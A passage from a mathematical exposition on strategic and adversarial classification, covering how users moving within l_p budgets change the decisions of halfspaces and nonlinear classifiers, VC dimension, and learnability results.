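where the middle step holds because the l_p size of a change never rises as p rises. Moving the feature with the largest weight by r, and nothing else, achieves the bound. So for every p from just above 0 up to 1, the largest change in the score is r times the largest absolute weight, exactly as in l1.

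The l1 ball of radius r is the convex hull of its corners, the points where a single coordinate has moved by r. The star-shaped ball for p = 1/2 lies inside the l1 ball and contains the same corners, so the two balls have the same convex hull. A linear score reaches its maximum over a convex hull at one of the points that generate the hull, so its maximum is the same over both balls.

At the same radius, every halfspace has the same margins and the same robust error under a p = 1/2 budget as under a p = 1 budget. Any l1 theorem about halfspaces therefore carries over to p = 1/2, even though the p = 1/2 ball is smaller and non-convex.

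The equivalence holds only if a single feature can move by the full r. Suppose no feature can change by more than 1 and the radius is 4. Under l1, a manipulator can change the four features with the largest weights by 1 each, but at p = 1/2 the budget covers only two. Under a Hamming budget with no such cap, a manipulator can move the score arbitrarily far by changing one feature with a nonzero weight, so every halfspace that has such a feature fails on every example.

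### A shifted cutoff or a margin on both sides

A strategic user can add up to r‖w‖_q to the score, so the final decision is positive exactly when the original score is at least t − r‖w‖_q. This shifts the boundary parallel to itself. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, describe the l2 case, in which users who move do so at right angles to the boundary and the induced class is again all linear classifiers. Under the other norms, users may move in other directions, but the induced class is the same.

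If every user has the same known radius r, the learner can cancel the gaming by raising the cutoff. Suppose a bank with weights (3, 4) wants to approve applicants whose honest score is at least 10, and r is 1. It should set the cutoff at 14 if the radius is measured in l1, 15 for l2 and 17 for l-infinity. Under l1, an applicant with an honest score of 10 can just reach 14, but one with 9.9 cannot. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that this works for any linear classifier, so the best achievable error rate and the best weights are the same as without manipulation. They add that the result ignores the burden on users. The applicant with a score of 10 now has to use the whole budget to get a loan that they would have received without any manipulation if nobody gamed the system.

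The correction is accurate only if the assumed costs are. If the bank plans for l2 but its applicants' costs follow l-infinity, applicants can gain 7 points against a correction of 5, so the bank approves everyone with an honest score of 8 or more. The gap between the corrections widens with the number of features. With 100 weights of 1 and a radius of 1, the right correction is 1 for l1, 10 for l2 and 100 for l-infinity.

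Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld studied a related mistake, in which the learner knows the norm but misjudges the relative costs of changing the features. They proved that for any such misjudgement, however small, there is a data distribution, deliberately chosen to be bad, on which a classifier with no errors under the assumed costs is wrong half the time under the true ones. They also analysed a less extreme case with two equally common groups, each normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If the ideal boundary lies three standard deviations from each group's centre, almost nobody is misclassified. A correction that is off by three standard deviations moves the effective boundary to the middle of one group and raises the error rate by about 25 percentage points. Deliberately overestimating how far people can move doesn't prevent errors, because it puts the cutoff out of reach for many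 applicants who deserve approval.

Adjusting the cutoff alone cannot protect against an adversary, who can push any example scoring within r‖w‖_q of the cutoff across it from either side. Raising the cutoff protects more negative examples but exposes more positive ones, so a halfspace has low robust error only if few examples lie that close to its boundary on either side.

### The VC dimension stays at d + 1

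The exponent affects how far the boundary shifts and how wide the unsafe strip is, but for p of at least 1 it does not change the dimension relevant to how many examples a learner needs. This adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of robust successes and failures. Cullina and colleagues showed that for halfspaces it is d + 1 under every such l_p budget, the same as with no adversary.

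For the proof, we can assume that the dual norm of the weights w is 1, because multiplying w and the cutoff t by the same positive number changes no decision. The signed margin of a labelled example (x, y), with y equal to +1 or −1, is then m = y(w·x − t), and the classifier is robustly right when m is greater than r. (The convention for ties does not affect the count.) For n fixed examples, the list of margins m₁, …, m_n depends linearly on the d + 1 numbers in w and t. If n is larger than d + 1, the possible lists cannot fill n-dimensional space, so some nonzero list u is perpendicular to all of them. We can choose the sign of u so that its entries add up to at least 0.

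Suppose a halfspace were robustly right on exactly those examples where u_i is positive. Each product u_i(m_i − r) would be at least 0, and at least one would be positive, so their sum would be positive. But the u_i m_i sum to 0, so the sum of the products equals −r Σu_i, which is at most 0. Therefore no halfspace can produce this pattern. The argument uses the exponent p only to fix the scale of the weights.

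For the other direction, halfspaces can label some set of d + 1 points in every way, and these points can be spread far enough apart that no allowed perturbation moves one across the relevant boundaries.

The theorem covers more than l_p balls. The set B of allowed changes can be any closed, convex set that is symmetric around zero, and the dimension is then

$$d+1-\dim(V_B),$$

where V_B is the largest linear subspace inside B, meaning the directions in which the adversary can move without limit. If an adversary can set two of ten features to any value at all, the dimension falls from 11 to 9. A halfspace that puts weight on either feature fails everywhere, so the useful ones are those on the other eight features. An l_p ball contains no such directions.

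The theorem does not apply directly to p below 1, because those balls are not convex. But the derivation above shows that a halfspace has the same robust errors at p = 1/2 as at p = 1, so the dimension is also d + 1 at p = 1/2.

### When people's stakes or costs differ

Real populations include both people who want a positive decision and people who do not. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of early Covid-19 testing rules. People who could work from home often wanted a test, while some lower-paid workers without sick leave preferred to avoid one because they feared losing income. In the paper's model, each person has a stake s, which is positive for someone who wants the positive label and negative for someone who wants to avoid it. Special cases of the model include adversaries and ordinary strategic users, who all have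 the same positive stake.

The cost of a change is a seminorm, which is like a norm except that some changes may be free. With the dual norm of the weights again set to 1, a person gets a positive decision exactly when w·x − t is at least −s. This condition is still linear in the weights and the cutoff, and Sundaram and colleagues obtained the same dimension, d + 1 minus the number of independent directions in which movement is free. The stakes can differ in size and sign as long as they are bounded. Each stake acts as a personal radius, so differences in radius do not make halfspaces harder to learn by this measure. The result assumes that the training data include each person's stake, which a bank or a health agency usually would not know.

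Unequal radii, however, affect accuracy. If applicants' radii range from 1 to 3 under l1 and the weights are (3, 4), their possible gains range from 4 to 12 points, and no single cutoff corrects for all of them. The possible gains of two applicants differ by the difference in their radii times the dual norm of the weights, so this learner also benefits from a small dual norm.

If each person can have a different norm, the dimension becomes infinite even with two features. Sundaram and colleagues prove this by placing n people at the same point and marking 2^n points on a circle around it, one for each possible group of people. Each person's ball is a polygon whose corners are the marked points for the groups that include that person, together with their mirror images. To accept only one group, the learner draws a line that cuts off only that group's point. Everyone in the group can reach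 the far side of the line, and nobody else's polygon extends past it. This works for every group and every n.

The construction needs an unlimited number of different norms. If a population contains only k norms, a set of people on whom every pattern of decisions is possible can include at most d + 1 people with each norm, because every pattern must also be possible within each subgroup. The dimension is therefore at most k(d + 1). For a population that mixes l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, the limit is 3(d + 1). Adding people with p = 1/2 does not raise it, because for halfspaces they behave like people with the l1 norm.

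### The best weights depend on the norm

The VC dimension describes the class as a whole and does not identify its most robust halfspace. Changing the norm can reverse the ranking of halfspaces by robustness.

In a noiseless example with 100 features, the label y is +1 or −1, the first feature equals y, and each of the other 99 equals 0.2y. One classifier puts all its weight on the first feature and another weights all 100 equally, both with a cutoff of 0. Both classify all unmanipulated data correctly. With weights of 1, the equal-weight classifier gives a positive example a score of 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. Dividing that score by the dual norm of the weights, which is 100 for l-infinity perturbations, 10 for l2 and 1 for l1, gives the example's distance from the boundary.

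| Budget | First feature only | Equal weights | Largest distance for any halfspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 1 | 0.208 | 1 |
| l2 | 1 | 2.08 | 2.23 |
| l1 and every p below 1 | 1 | 20.8 | 20.8 |

At an l-infinity radius of 0.25, the equal-weight classifier has a robust error of 100% and the single-feature classifier has a robust error of 0%. At an l1 radius of 5, the results are reversed. Unperturbed training data give no reason to prefer either classifier, so a learner that ignores the budget could easily choose the wrong one.

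Under l-infinity, the adversary has a separate allowance for every feature, so each feature that receives weight is another point of attack. A feature with weight 1 and a value of g on positive examples adds g to the score and lets the adversary subtract r. At r = 0.25 the first feature contributes a net 0.75, and each of the others loses 0.05. Together the 99 weak features lose 4.95, which more than wipes out the benefit of the strong one. Sparse weights are best in this case. (If the features were noisy, averaging over several could still help, and the learner would have to balance the two effects.)

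Under l1 or any smaller p, the adversary does best to put the whole budget into the feature with the largest weight. Once one feature has a weight of 1, raising the others to 1 doesn't help the adversary, and each informative feature makes the score harder to overturn, so spreading the weight works better under these budgets. The l2 budget is in between, and its best weights are proportional to how informative the features are, with 1 for the first and 0.2 for each of the rest.

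Training can account for the attacker's norm by penalising the dual norm of the weights. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) applies an earlier theorem about the support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier whose loss also penalises correct answers too close to the boundary. Under mild conditions, minimising that loss against worst-case changes to the training data, with a limit on their total size, is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the dual norm. The usual SVM, which penalises the l2 norm of the weights, therefore suits an l2 attacker. An l1 attacker calls for a penalty on the largest absolute weight, which tends to even the weights out, and an l-infinity attacker for one on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero.

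Demontis and colleagues tested this on spam, where the attacker adds or removes a few words, and on malicious PDF files, where the attacker inserts extra keywords. In both cases the SVM that penalised the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) used the same kind of penalty to make a linear detector of Android malware harder to evade. Spreading the weights evenly has a drawback, since a detector on a phone runs faster if most of its weights are zero. They therefore also tried mixing the two penalties, which gave much sparser weights and was still reasonably robust to attack.

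The distance from actual examples to the boundary, counting only changes the attacker can make, is a better guide to security than the weights alone. Demontis and colleagues measure the evenness of the weights as the average absolute weight divided by the largest, which is 0.01 for the single-feature classifier above and 1 for the equal-weight one. This measure was misleading on the PDF files, where the mixed penalty produced a more secure classifier than the standard SVM but less even weights. The attacker could add keywords but not safely remove them, so a large weight on a keyword that signals malware did not help the attacker, yet it still lowered the evenness. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) adds that evenness does not depend on the data.

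The 100-feature example also shows how much the restriction to halfspaces can matter when p is below 1. Every halfspace fails there once the radius reaches 20.8, whether p is 1 or 1/2. Another classifier could assign each input the label of the nearer of the two original points, measuring distance by the sum of the square roots of the absolute coordinate differences. The two points are 64.03 apart on this measure, so moving either one by up to 32 cannot change its prediction. For p = 1/2, that is a radius of 32² = 1,024, about 49 times the radius at which every halfspace fails.

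## What a classifier with curves or corners becomes under each norm

Enlarging the positive region of a halfspace only shifts its cutoff, but with any other classifier it can also change the region's shape. The enlarged region is the union of the l_p balls of radius r around all the originally accepted points, so corners that stick out of the original region take on the shape of the ball.

### Two minimum requirements

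Suppose a lender requires a minimum income and a minimum account history. Measure each feature from its minimum, in units equally hard to change, so that the lender accepts the quadrant where x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0. With r = 1, an applicant who misses only one requirement, by no more than 1, can fix it under any p. One who falls short by u on the first and v on the second can make up both shortfalls if u^p + v^p is at most 1 (or, for l-infinity, if neither shortfall exceeds 1). When the shortfalls are equal, each can be as large as 2^(−1/p).

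| Budget | Largest equal shortfall | Shape of the new corner | Share of the corner square that gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 1 | square | 100% |
| l2 | 0.71 | round | 79% |
| l1 | 0.5 | bevelled | 50% |
| p = 1/2 | 0.25 | hollow | 17% |

The corner square contains everyone who misses both requirements by between 0 and 1. Adding requirements widens the gap between the norms. With ten requirements, an applicant can miss each one by up to 1 under l-infinity, 0.32 under l2, 0.1 under l1 and 0.01 at p = 1/2.

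The hollow corner means that a convex region has become non-convex. This cannot happen when p is at least 1. If two people can reach accepted points by within-budget changes δ and ε, the person halfway between them can reach the point halfway between their targets by the change (δ + ε)/2. This change is within the budget by the triangle inequality, and the halfway target is accepted because the original region is convex. The triangle inequality fails at p = 1/2. Applicants at (−1, 0) and (0, −1) both get in, but the one at (−1/2, −1/2) needs a change of size 2, which is over budget.

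The p = 1/2 and l1 budgets are equivalent for halfspaces but not for the quadrant, because the quadrant imposes two conditions at once. A move of 1/2 in both features has l1 norm 1, so replacing the star-shaped ball with its convex hull would wrongly accept this applicant.

The equivalence returns if the lender accepts anyone who meets at least one of the two requirements. The positive region is then a union of two halfspaces, and enlarging the union is the same as enlarging each halfspace separately. For every p, the lender accepts everyone with x₁ or x₂ of at least −1, and the corner stays square. More generally, if the negative region is a convex polygon, or a convex polytope in higher dimensions, each face moves inwards as a halfspace boundary would, so p = 1/2 again gives the same result as l1.

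Against an adversary, a positive example in the quadrant is safe only if both coordinates are at least 1, whatever p is. A negative example is safe only if it lies outside the enlarged quadrant, whose shape depends on p. Changing p therefore affects only the negative side of the unsafe strip.

### Curved boundaries under l2

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld worked out what happens to each point on the decision boundary when distance is l2. On a smooth stretch, the people who can only just reach a boundary point stand at distance r from it, at right angles to the boundary. Each old boundary point then produces one new one. There are three exceptions:

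- A point vanishes if everyone who might have moved to it has a cheaper way in. This happens where the boundary bends too tightly around the negative region, or where another part of the positive region is close by.
- An outward corner spreads into an arc of radius r, as in the quadrant.
- Several points can collide. If the negative region is a disc of radius exactly r, every point on its edge maps to the centre.

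How much a smooth boundary bends at a point is its curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. Count κ as positive if the circle lies on the positive side and negative if it lies on the negative side. Enlargement adds r to the radius of a positive disc and subtracts r from that of a negative one, and in both cases the new curvature is

$$\kappa' = \frac{\kappa}{1+r\kappa}.$$

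With r = 1, a positive disc of radius 1/2 grows to radius 3/2, so its curvature falls from 2 to 0.67. A negative disc of radius 3 shrinks to radius 2, and its curvature goes from −0.33 to −0.5. Manipulation therefore flattens bulges of the positive region but sharpens bulges of the negative region, whereas Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld had expected it to smooth the boundary everywhere. However large κ is, κ′ never exceeds 1/r, the curvature of the arc that replaces a corner. At κ = −1/r the formula's denominator is zero and the new boundary has a kink. Points with more negative curvature vanish. With more than two features, the formula applies to the curvature in each direction separately.

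Regions can also merge or split. Suppose a strip 1.5 units wide joins two large negative areas, and r is 1. Every point in the strip is within 0.75 of the positive side, so the whole strip becomes positive. This splits the negative region in two and joins the positive regions on either side of the strip.

### Boundaries that no classifier can produce

For every p, a lender can achieve a target region G exactly when the balls of radius r that lie inside G cover it. This is because every final positive region is a union of balls of radius r, and accepting a point whose ball extends beyond G would let in someone from outside. If the balls do cover G, the lender should accept exactly the points whose whole ball lies inside it.

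In the quadrant example, suppose the lender wants to approve exactly the people who honestly meet both requirements. The safe points are those with both coordinates at least 1. If the lender accepts only these points, everyone in the quadrant can still get approved under l-infinity. Under l2, the rule excludes applicants beyond the rounded corner, who occupy 21% of the corner square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The excluded share is 50% under l1 and 83% at p = 1/2. These applicants meet both requirements, but the lender cannot admit all of them without also admitting people who don't. Halfspaces don't have this problem, because raising the cutoff cancels the manipulation completely.

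Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld list four kinds of positive region that are impossible under l2:

- a region that is smaller than a ball of radius r
- a strip narrower than 2r
- a region whose boundary has a curvature above 1/r
- a region with an outward corner between straight edges.

The rule against corners also holds for every p strictly between 1 and infinity, because those balls have no corners either. It fails for l-infinity, where the quadrant is a counterexample, and for p of 1 or less. Under l1 or p = 1/2, a lender can produce the wedge where x₁ is at least |x₂| by accepting the same wedge moved one unit to the right.

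Different classifiers can also lead to identical decisions. For example, removing a single point from the interior of the accepted region usually changes no decisions, because anyone at that point can move slightly and still be accepted.

A universal approximator is a class of classifiers that can come as close as desired to any decision boundary. Many families of neural networks have this property, as do polynomial classifiers, but they lose it under manipulation. Suppose the target is a disc of radius 0.9r in the plane, with everything outside it negative. A classifier that accepts nothing nearby misses the disc entirely. Accepting even one point lets in the full disc of radius r around it, and at least 19% of that disc's area lies outside the target. Larger networks have the same problem, and it arises for every other p, with l_p balls in place of discs.

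The accuracy lost to manipulation depends on how finely the two labels are mixed. In an extreme case, the inputs are the whole numbers on a line and the labels alternate. A classifier can label them all correctly if there is no manipulation. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that manipulation limits accuracy to at most 1/2 + 1/⌊2r + 1⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For r = 10 that is 55%. In another example, each positive point in the plane sits inside a tiny triangle of three negative points. At least one of the negatives can also reach any location the positive point can reach, so accepting the positive point never raises accuracy. The best classifier rejects every point and is right 75% of the time.

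Manipulation can also help when the class is too limited to fit the data. Suppose the only available classifier accepts every point at 2 or above, r is 1, and the data consist of positive points at 1.5 and 3 and a negative point at 0. Manipulation raises accuracy from two thirds to 100%, because the point at 1.5 can move to 2 and be accepted.

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also tested less contrived data, drawing 25 points from each of two normal distributions in the plane. Both had standard deviation 1, and their centres were between 0 and 5 apart. For l2 radii of 0.5, 1 and 2, they searched over unions of discs for the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach on those 50 points, and averaged the results over 20 datasets. Without manipulation, this maximum is always 100%. With manipulation, it fell as the groups moved closer together, and it fell further for larger radii. When the groups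 overlapped heavily, it was still well above the accuracy of the best straight line. However, the comparison favours the curved classifiers because it measures how well they can fit 50 known points, some of them noise, rather than how well they would classify new ones.

Training such a classifier is also harder, because there is generally no formula for where users will move. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, treat each response as a search for the change that gets the user accepted with the least effort, provided that effort is less than acceptance is worth. They use Lagrange multipliers to turn these two conditions into penalties, then search by gradient steps. On a public dataset of borrowers, an ordinary neural network's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 50.0% once the simulated applicants responded. Training against the simulated responses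 raised accuracy after manipulation to 54.3% but lowered accuracy on unmanipulated data to 62.5%. Geary (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, improved the training by also calculating how each change to the classifier would alter the responses. Neither paper shows how much of the lost accuracy is unavoidable and how much better training could recover.

### How the VC dimension changes

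For halfspaces, the induced class has the same VC dimension as the original. In general it can be smaller or larger.

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found classes whose VC dimension drops from infinity to 0. In a version of their example with r = 1/2, each classifier accepts the whole plane except for discs of radius 0.4 around some set of points with whole-number coordinates. There is a classifier for every such set, so the class can label the whole-number points in every possible way. But anyone inside a disc can leave it by moving 0.4, which is less than r, so every classifier ends up accepting everyone. The induced class therefore contains a single function, which is trivially learnable but useless to a lender who wants to reject some applicants.

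The drop depends on the discs having a fixed size. Many common classes, including polynomials, polytopes and most neural networks, are closed under rescaling, so stretching any classifier in the class gives another member. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld proved that if such a class has a finite VC dimension, manipulation cannot reduce it. We can take a largest set of points that the class can label in every way, and stretch the points and the classifiers together until every rejected point is more than r from the accepted region. No rejected point can then gain acceptance by moving, so the class can still label the set in every way. The proof works for every p, since doubling a change doubles its l_p size.

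To see how the VC dimension can grow, consider the classifiers that accept exactly one point. Their VC dimension is 1, because no classifier in the class can accept two points. The induced class consists of all balls of radius r, which can overlap. Under l2 its VC dimension is d + 1. (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld obtain similar growth from small separate balls. The centres they specify work only in the plane, but the single-point class gives the same growth in any dimension.)

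The VC dimension of balls depends on the exponent, unlike that of halfspaces. In *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning*, Do, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) found five points in three dimensions that l1 balls of a fixed radius can label in every way, while l2 balls can do this for at most four points. For balls of all sizes, Gómez Gómez and Kaufmann (2021) proved in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of products of intervals in $\mathbb{R}^d$* that the VC dimension is d + 1 in l2 and ⌊(3d + 1)/2⌋ in l-infinity. For l1, Do and colleagues showed that it is at least 5⌊d/3⌋ and at most of order d log d. With 30 features, the VC dimension is 31 for l2, 45 for l-infinity and at least 50 for l1. A lender who accepts everyone within some distance of an ideal applicant uses a ball as a classifier. For p of at least 1, manipulation only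 adds r to the radius of each ball, and the VC dimension stays the same.

Polytopes are a richer class. Kupavskii (2020), in *The VC-dimension of k-vertex d-polytopes*, proved that polytopes with at most k vertices have VC dimension at most 8d²k log₂ k. The kd coordinates of the vertices determine the polytope. A point lies inside it exactly when it lies in the convex hull of some d + 1 of the vertices, which the signs of certain polynomials in the coordinates determine. By a classical theorem, these polynomials can produce at most about (100tk^d)^(kd) sign patterns for t points, which grows much more slowly in t than the 2^t patterns needed to label the points in every way.

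Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld showed that when points inside the polytope are labelled positive, the induced class has a VC dimension of O(kd² log k) under l1, l2 and l-infinity. They describe the enlarged region as a larger polytope combined with a ball around each of the k vertices. The balls add a term of order kd log k, or slightly more for l1, which is smaller than the polytope's term.

This description is accurate in the plane but incomplete in higher dimensions. A cube enlarged under l2 also has rounded edges, which balls around its eight corners don't cover. The bound still holds because Kupavskii's counting argument also works directly on the enlarged region. A point belongs to that region exactly when it is within r of the convex hull of some d + 1 vertices. For all three norms, the signs of polynomials can again determine whether a point meets this condition, and the extra polynomials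 don't change the order of the bound.

When the inside is negative, the polytope shrinks and its corners stay sharp. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld argue that the VC dimension then cannot increase, since the smaller polytope has no more vertices than the original. This limit on vertices holds in the plane for every p, but it can fail in three dimensions. Under l2, a pyramid on an oblong base can shrink to a shape with six vertices instead of five, because a ridge replaces its tip. Shrinking never adds faces, so this problem does not arise for a class of polytopes defined by their number of faces.

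Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also measured the complexity of individual boundaries. They generated random polynomial classifiers of degree 1 to 10 on a square with sides of 200, and enlarged the positive regions by l2 radii from 2 to 40. For each of 100 classifiers per setting, they looked for the lowest-degree polynomial that fitted the new boundary well. The degree hardly changed at small radii, then rose as the radius grew, because collisions created kinks that are hard to fit with a polynomial. At the largest radii, the degree was still higher for simple classifiers but dropped considerably for high-degree ones, because much of their original boundary had vanished.

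The results differ in how far they extend beyond l2:

| Result | Exponents for which it holds |
|---|---|
| Curvature formula and the cap of 1/r | l2 |
| No outward corners between straight edges | p strictly between 1 and infinity |
| Universal approximators stop being universal | every p |
| VC dimension can fall from infinity to 0 | every p, with l_p balls as the holes |
| VC dimension cannot fall if the class is closed under rescaling | every p |
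| Order kd² log k for positive polytopes | l1, l2 and l-infinity |

None of these results limits how much the VC dimension of an arbitrary class can grow. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conjectured that a learnable class stays learnable under any norm, but Filmus and colleagues have since found a counterexample on the real line.

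## Checking that the induced class can still be learned

In Filmus and colleagues' counterexample, every classifier accepts only isolated points on a line. The class has VC dimension 1, so without manipulation it is among the easiest to learn. Once users can move by some fixed distance, however small, the induced class has infinite VC dimension, and no amount of training data is enough to learn it.

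### The counterexample with three users

A version with three users shows how this happens. The users are at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, and each can move by up to 1/3. The class has one classifier for every group of users, including the empty group. Each group has a code, found by adding 0.1 if user 1 belongs to it, 0.01 if user 2 does and 0.001 if user 3 does. The group's classifier accepts one point for each member, which is the member's number plus the code.

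| Group | Code | Accepted points |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3.001 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.11 | 1.11, 2.11 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.101 | 1.101, 3.101 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.011 | 2.011, 3.011 |
| all three | 0.111 | 1.111, 2.111, 3.111 |

No accepted point appears in two rows, because the decimals differ. To label two points in every possible way, the class would need one classifier that accepts both and another that accepts only the first, which would put the first point in two rows. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

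When users can move by up to 1/3, user 1 can reach any point from 1 to 1⅔, which includes every accepted point that begins with 1 and none that begins with 2 or 3. The same holds for the other two users, so each classifier accepts exactly the users in its group, and the induced class can label the three users in all eight ways. Before manipulation, the decimals of a single positive example were enough to identify the classifier. After manipulation they no longer are, because a user can reach an accepted point that begins with their number whatever its decimals are.

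With n users and n decimals, the VC dimension rises from 1 to n. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common users, and a coin toss for each one decides whether they belong to the group. A learner with 100 examples has seen at most 100 users and can only guess about the remaining 900 or more, so its error rate averages at least 45%. The full class of Filmus and colleagues contains a block of classifiers for each combination of n and a range of radii between consecutive powers of 2, with the blocks laid side by side along the line. Every radius therefore has suitable blocks of every size n.

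On a line, every l_p ball is the same interval, so no choice of p prevents this. The example extends to d features if we place the same points along one axis, where every l_p size is again the absolute value.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, had already used the same coding idea in the adversarial setting, for balls in any metric. They start with m positive examples whose balls do not overlap. Each classifier answers "negative" only at points that no other classifier uses, one inside the ball of each example it is meant to get wrong. The class has VC dimension at most 1, yet it can produce every pattern of robust errors on the m examples. The construction also covers p below 1, because the sum of the p-th powers of the coordinate differences is a metric with the same balls. The consequences are less severe than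 for strategic users, because an improper learner can still succeed against the adversary.

Simple reachable sets do not prevent this failure either. Filmus and colleagues also divide the line into intervals of length 1 and let each user move anywhere within their own interval. The intervals never overlap, so the class of intervals also has VC dimension 1, but a similar code again gives the induced class infinite VC dimension.

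Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, avoid the problem by changing the loss. The new loss counts an error if the classifier is wrong about the user's original position, and also if it rejects a user who could reach an accepted point. Every class with finite VC dimension is then learnable, although some classes need an improper learner. In the three-user example, the classifier for the empty group becomes the best choice, because accepting a user through manipulation never counts as a success. However, a lender who raises the cutoff to cancel out gaming incurs an error for every good applicant who has to move.

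### Writing classifiers and budgets as formulas

Filmus and colleagues keep the original goal but restrict the classes and budgets, requiring a first-order formula for each. Such a formula may use real numbers, addition, multiplication, the exponential function, comparisons, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "there is a number such that" and "for every number".

A class is definable if a single formula H(z, a) covers all its members, where z is the input and a is a list of k adjustable parameters. For halfspaces the formula is a₁z₁ + … + a_d z_d ≥ a_{d+1}, with k = d + 1. A second formula N(x, z) has to hold exactly when a user at x can reach z. The classifier with parameters a then gives this user a positive final decision exactly when

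$$\text{there is a } z \text{ such that } N(x,z) \text{ and } H(z,a).$$

This is another first-order formula with the same k parameters, so the induced class is definable too. Filmus and colleagues proved that it is always learnable.

The proof uses Wilkie's 1996 theorem that any set of real numbers defined by such a formula consists of finitely many points and intervals, a property called o-minimality. Suppose first that the class has a single parameter. For each user, the parameter values that lead to acceptance form at most N points and intervals, with the same N for every user. Together, m users have at most 2Nm endpoints, which divide the possible parameter values into at most 4Nm + 1 pieces (counting each endpoint as a piece). No decision changes within a piece, so the class can label the m users in at most 4Nm + 1 ways, far fewer than 2^m when m is large.

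If there are k parameters, we can remove them one at a time using an argument by Johnson and Laskowski. This shows that m users can have at most Cm^k labellings, for some constant C. If C were 1 and k were 3, ten users could have at most 1,000 of the 1,024 possible labellings, so the VC dimension would be at most 9.

In the counterexample, no single N works for every user. If we treat the code as the parameter, user i gets in when the code's ith decimal is 1. Between 0 and 1, the numbers whose ith decimal is 1 form 10^(i−1) separate intervals, or a million for user 7. No single first-order formula of the permitted kind can pick out the ith decimal for every i.

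Most classifiers in ordinary use are definable. For example, a decision tree of fixed depth accepts an input that satisfies every inequality on at least one path from the root to a positive leaf. A tree of depth 3 with linear tests on ten features has up to seven tests with 11 coefficients each, so k is 77.

A neural network of fixed size is built from additions, multiplications and activation functions, and its weights are the parameters. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with 0, needs only comparisons, while the sigmoid needs the exponential. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, checked the components of modern networks, including convolution, attention, pooling and normalisation, and concluded that every fixed architecture built from them is learnable from finitely many examples, however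 large its weights. This includes transformers, the networks behind current language models, if the input length is fixed.

Kratsios and colleagues prove their theorem for unmanipulated inputs and list robust learning as future work. The formula for the induced class provides part of that extension, because a definable network class stays definable when we add the condition "there is a z within reach". They also point out that finite sample complexity is too coarse a property for choosing between architectures, which is also true under manipulation.

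### The formula for an l_p ball

For an l_p ball, the formula has to express that the sum of |x_i − z_i|^p is at most r^p. Powers with an arbitrary exponent are not in the language, but for any positive t we have

$$t^p = \exp(p\log t),$$

and v = log t means the same as exp(v) = t. So z is in the ball exactly when there are numbers u₁, …, u_d and v₁, …, v_d such that u₁ + … + u_d ≤ r^p and, for each coordinate i, one of these holds:

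- x_i = z_i and u_i = 0
- exp(v_i) = |x_i − z_i| and u_i = exp(p v_i).

For a change of 9 at p = 1/2, v is log 9, about 2.20, and u is exp(1.10), or 3. The formula does not require p to be at least 1, because it does not use the triangle inequality or convexity. The learnability theorem therefore covers the star-shaped balls as well.

Many exponents have simpler descriptions:

| Budget | Conditions that describe the ball |
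|---|---|
| l-infinity | 2d linear inequalities |
| l2 | one quadratic inequality |
| l1 | 2^d linear inequalities, or 2d + 1 with d extra variables |
| p = 1/2 | d equations of degree 4 and d + 1 linear inequalities, with d extra variables |
| irrational p | exponentials, as above |
| Hamming budget of b | at least d − b of the d equations x_i = z_i |

The l1 ball has one inequality for each choice of plus or minus signs for the d changes, which makes 1,024 inequalities for ten features and a number with 925 digits for a CIFAR-10 image. A shorter description introduces a variable u_i for each feature, requires it to be at least x_i − z_i and at least z_i − x_i, and requires the u_i to add up to at most r. For p = 1/2, we can require u_i to be at least 0 and to satisfy u_i⁴ = (x_i − z_i)², which makes it the square root of the absolute change. Any fraction works the same way. At p = 0.7,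 the equation is u_i²⁰ = (x_i − z_i)¹⁴. Exponentials are therefore necessary only for irrational p, and nobody needs to choose an irrational p in practice.

The radius can depend on the user. In one of Filmus and colleagues' examples, the second feature represents resources, and a user at (x₁, x₂) can move up to x₂ in l2 distance if x₂ is positive and cannot move otherwise. Even p may vary between users, as long as a formula gives it in terms of the features. This is consistent with Sundaram and colleagues' result that halfspaces can become unlearnable when everyone has their own norm, because their construction assigns an unlimited number of norms without such a formula.

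### How large the VC dimension can become

When both formulas use only polynomials and contain no "there is" or "for every", Filmus and colleagues have an explicit bound on the VC dimension of the induced class:

$$O(k^2\, d \log D).$$

Here k is the number of parameters, d is the number of features (l in the paper), and D is the number of polynomials in the two formulas times their highest degree. The O omits a constant factor.

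The proof first eliminates the phrase "there is a z". For a threshold classifier on a line, "there is a z within r of x that is at least t" reduces to x ≥ t − r. Tarski showed that polynomial conditions can always be reduced this way, but the result can be much longer. For each user, the reduction produces up to D^(O(kd)) polynomials in the k parameters, and their signs determine the decision. As with polytopes, a classical theorem limits the number of sign patterns. For M polynomials of degree Δ, the limit is (cMΔ/k)^k, where c is a constant. So m users can have at most (Cm)^k D^(O(k²d)) labellings, and comparing this with 2^m gives the bound. Without manipulation, the corresponding bound is of order k log D, so the extra factor of kd comes from the elimination step.

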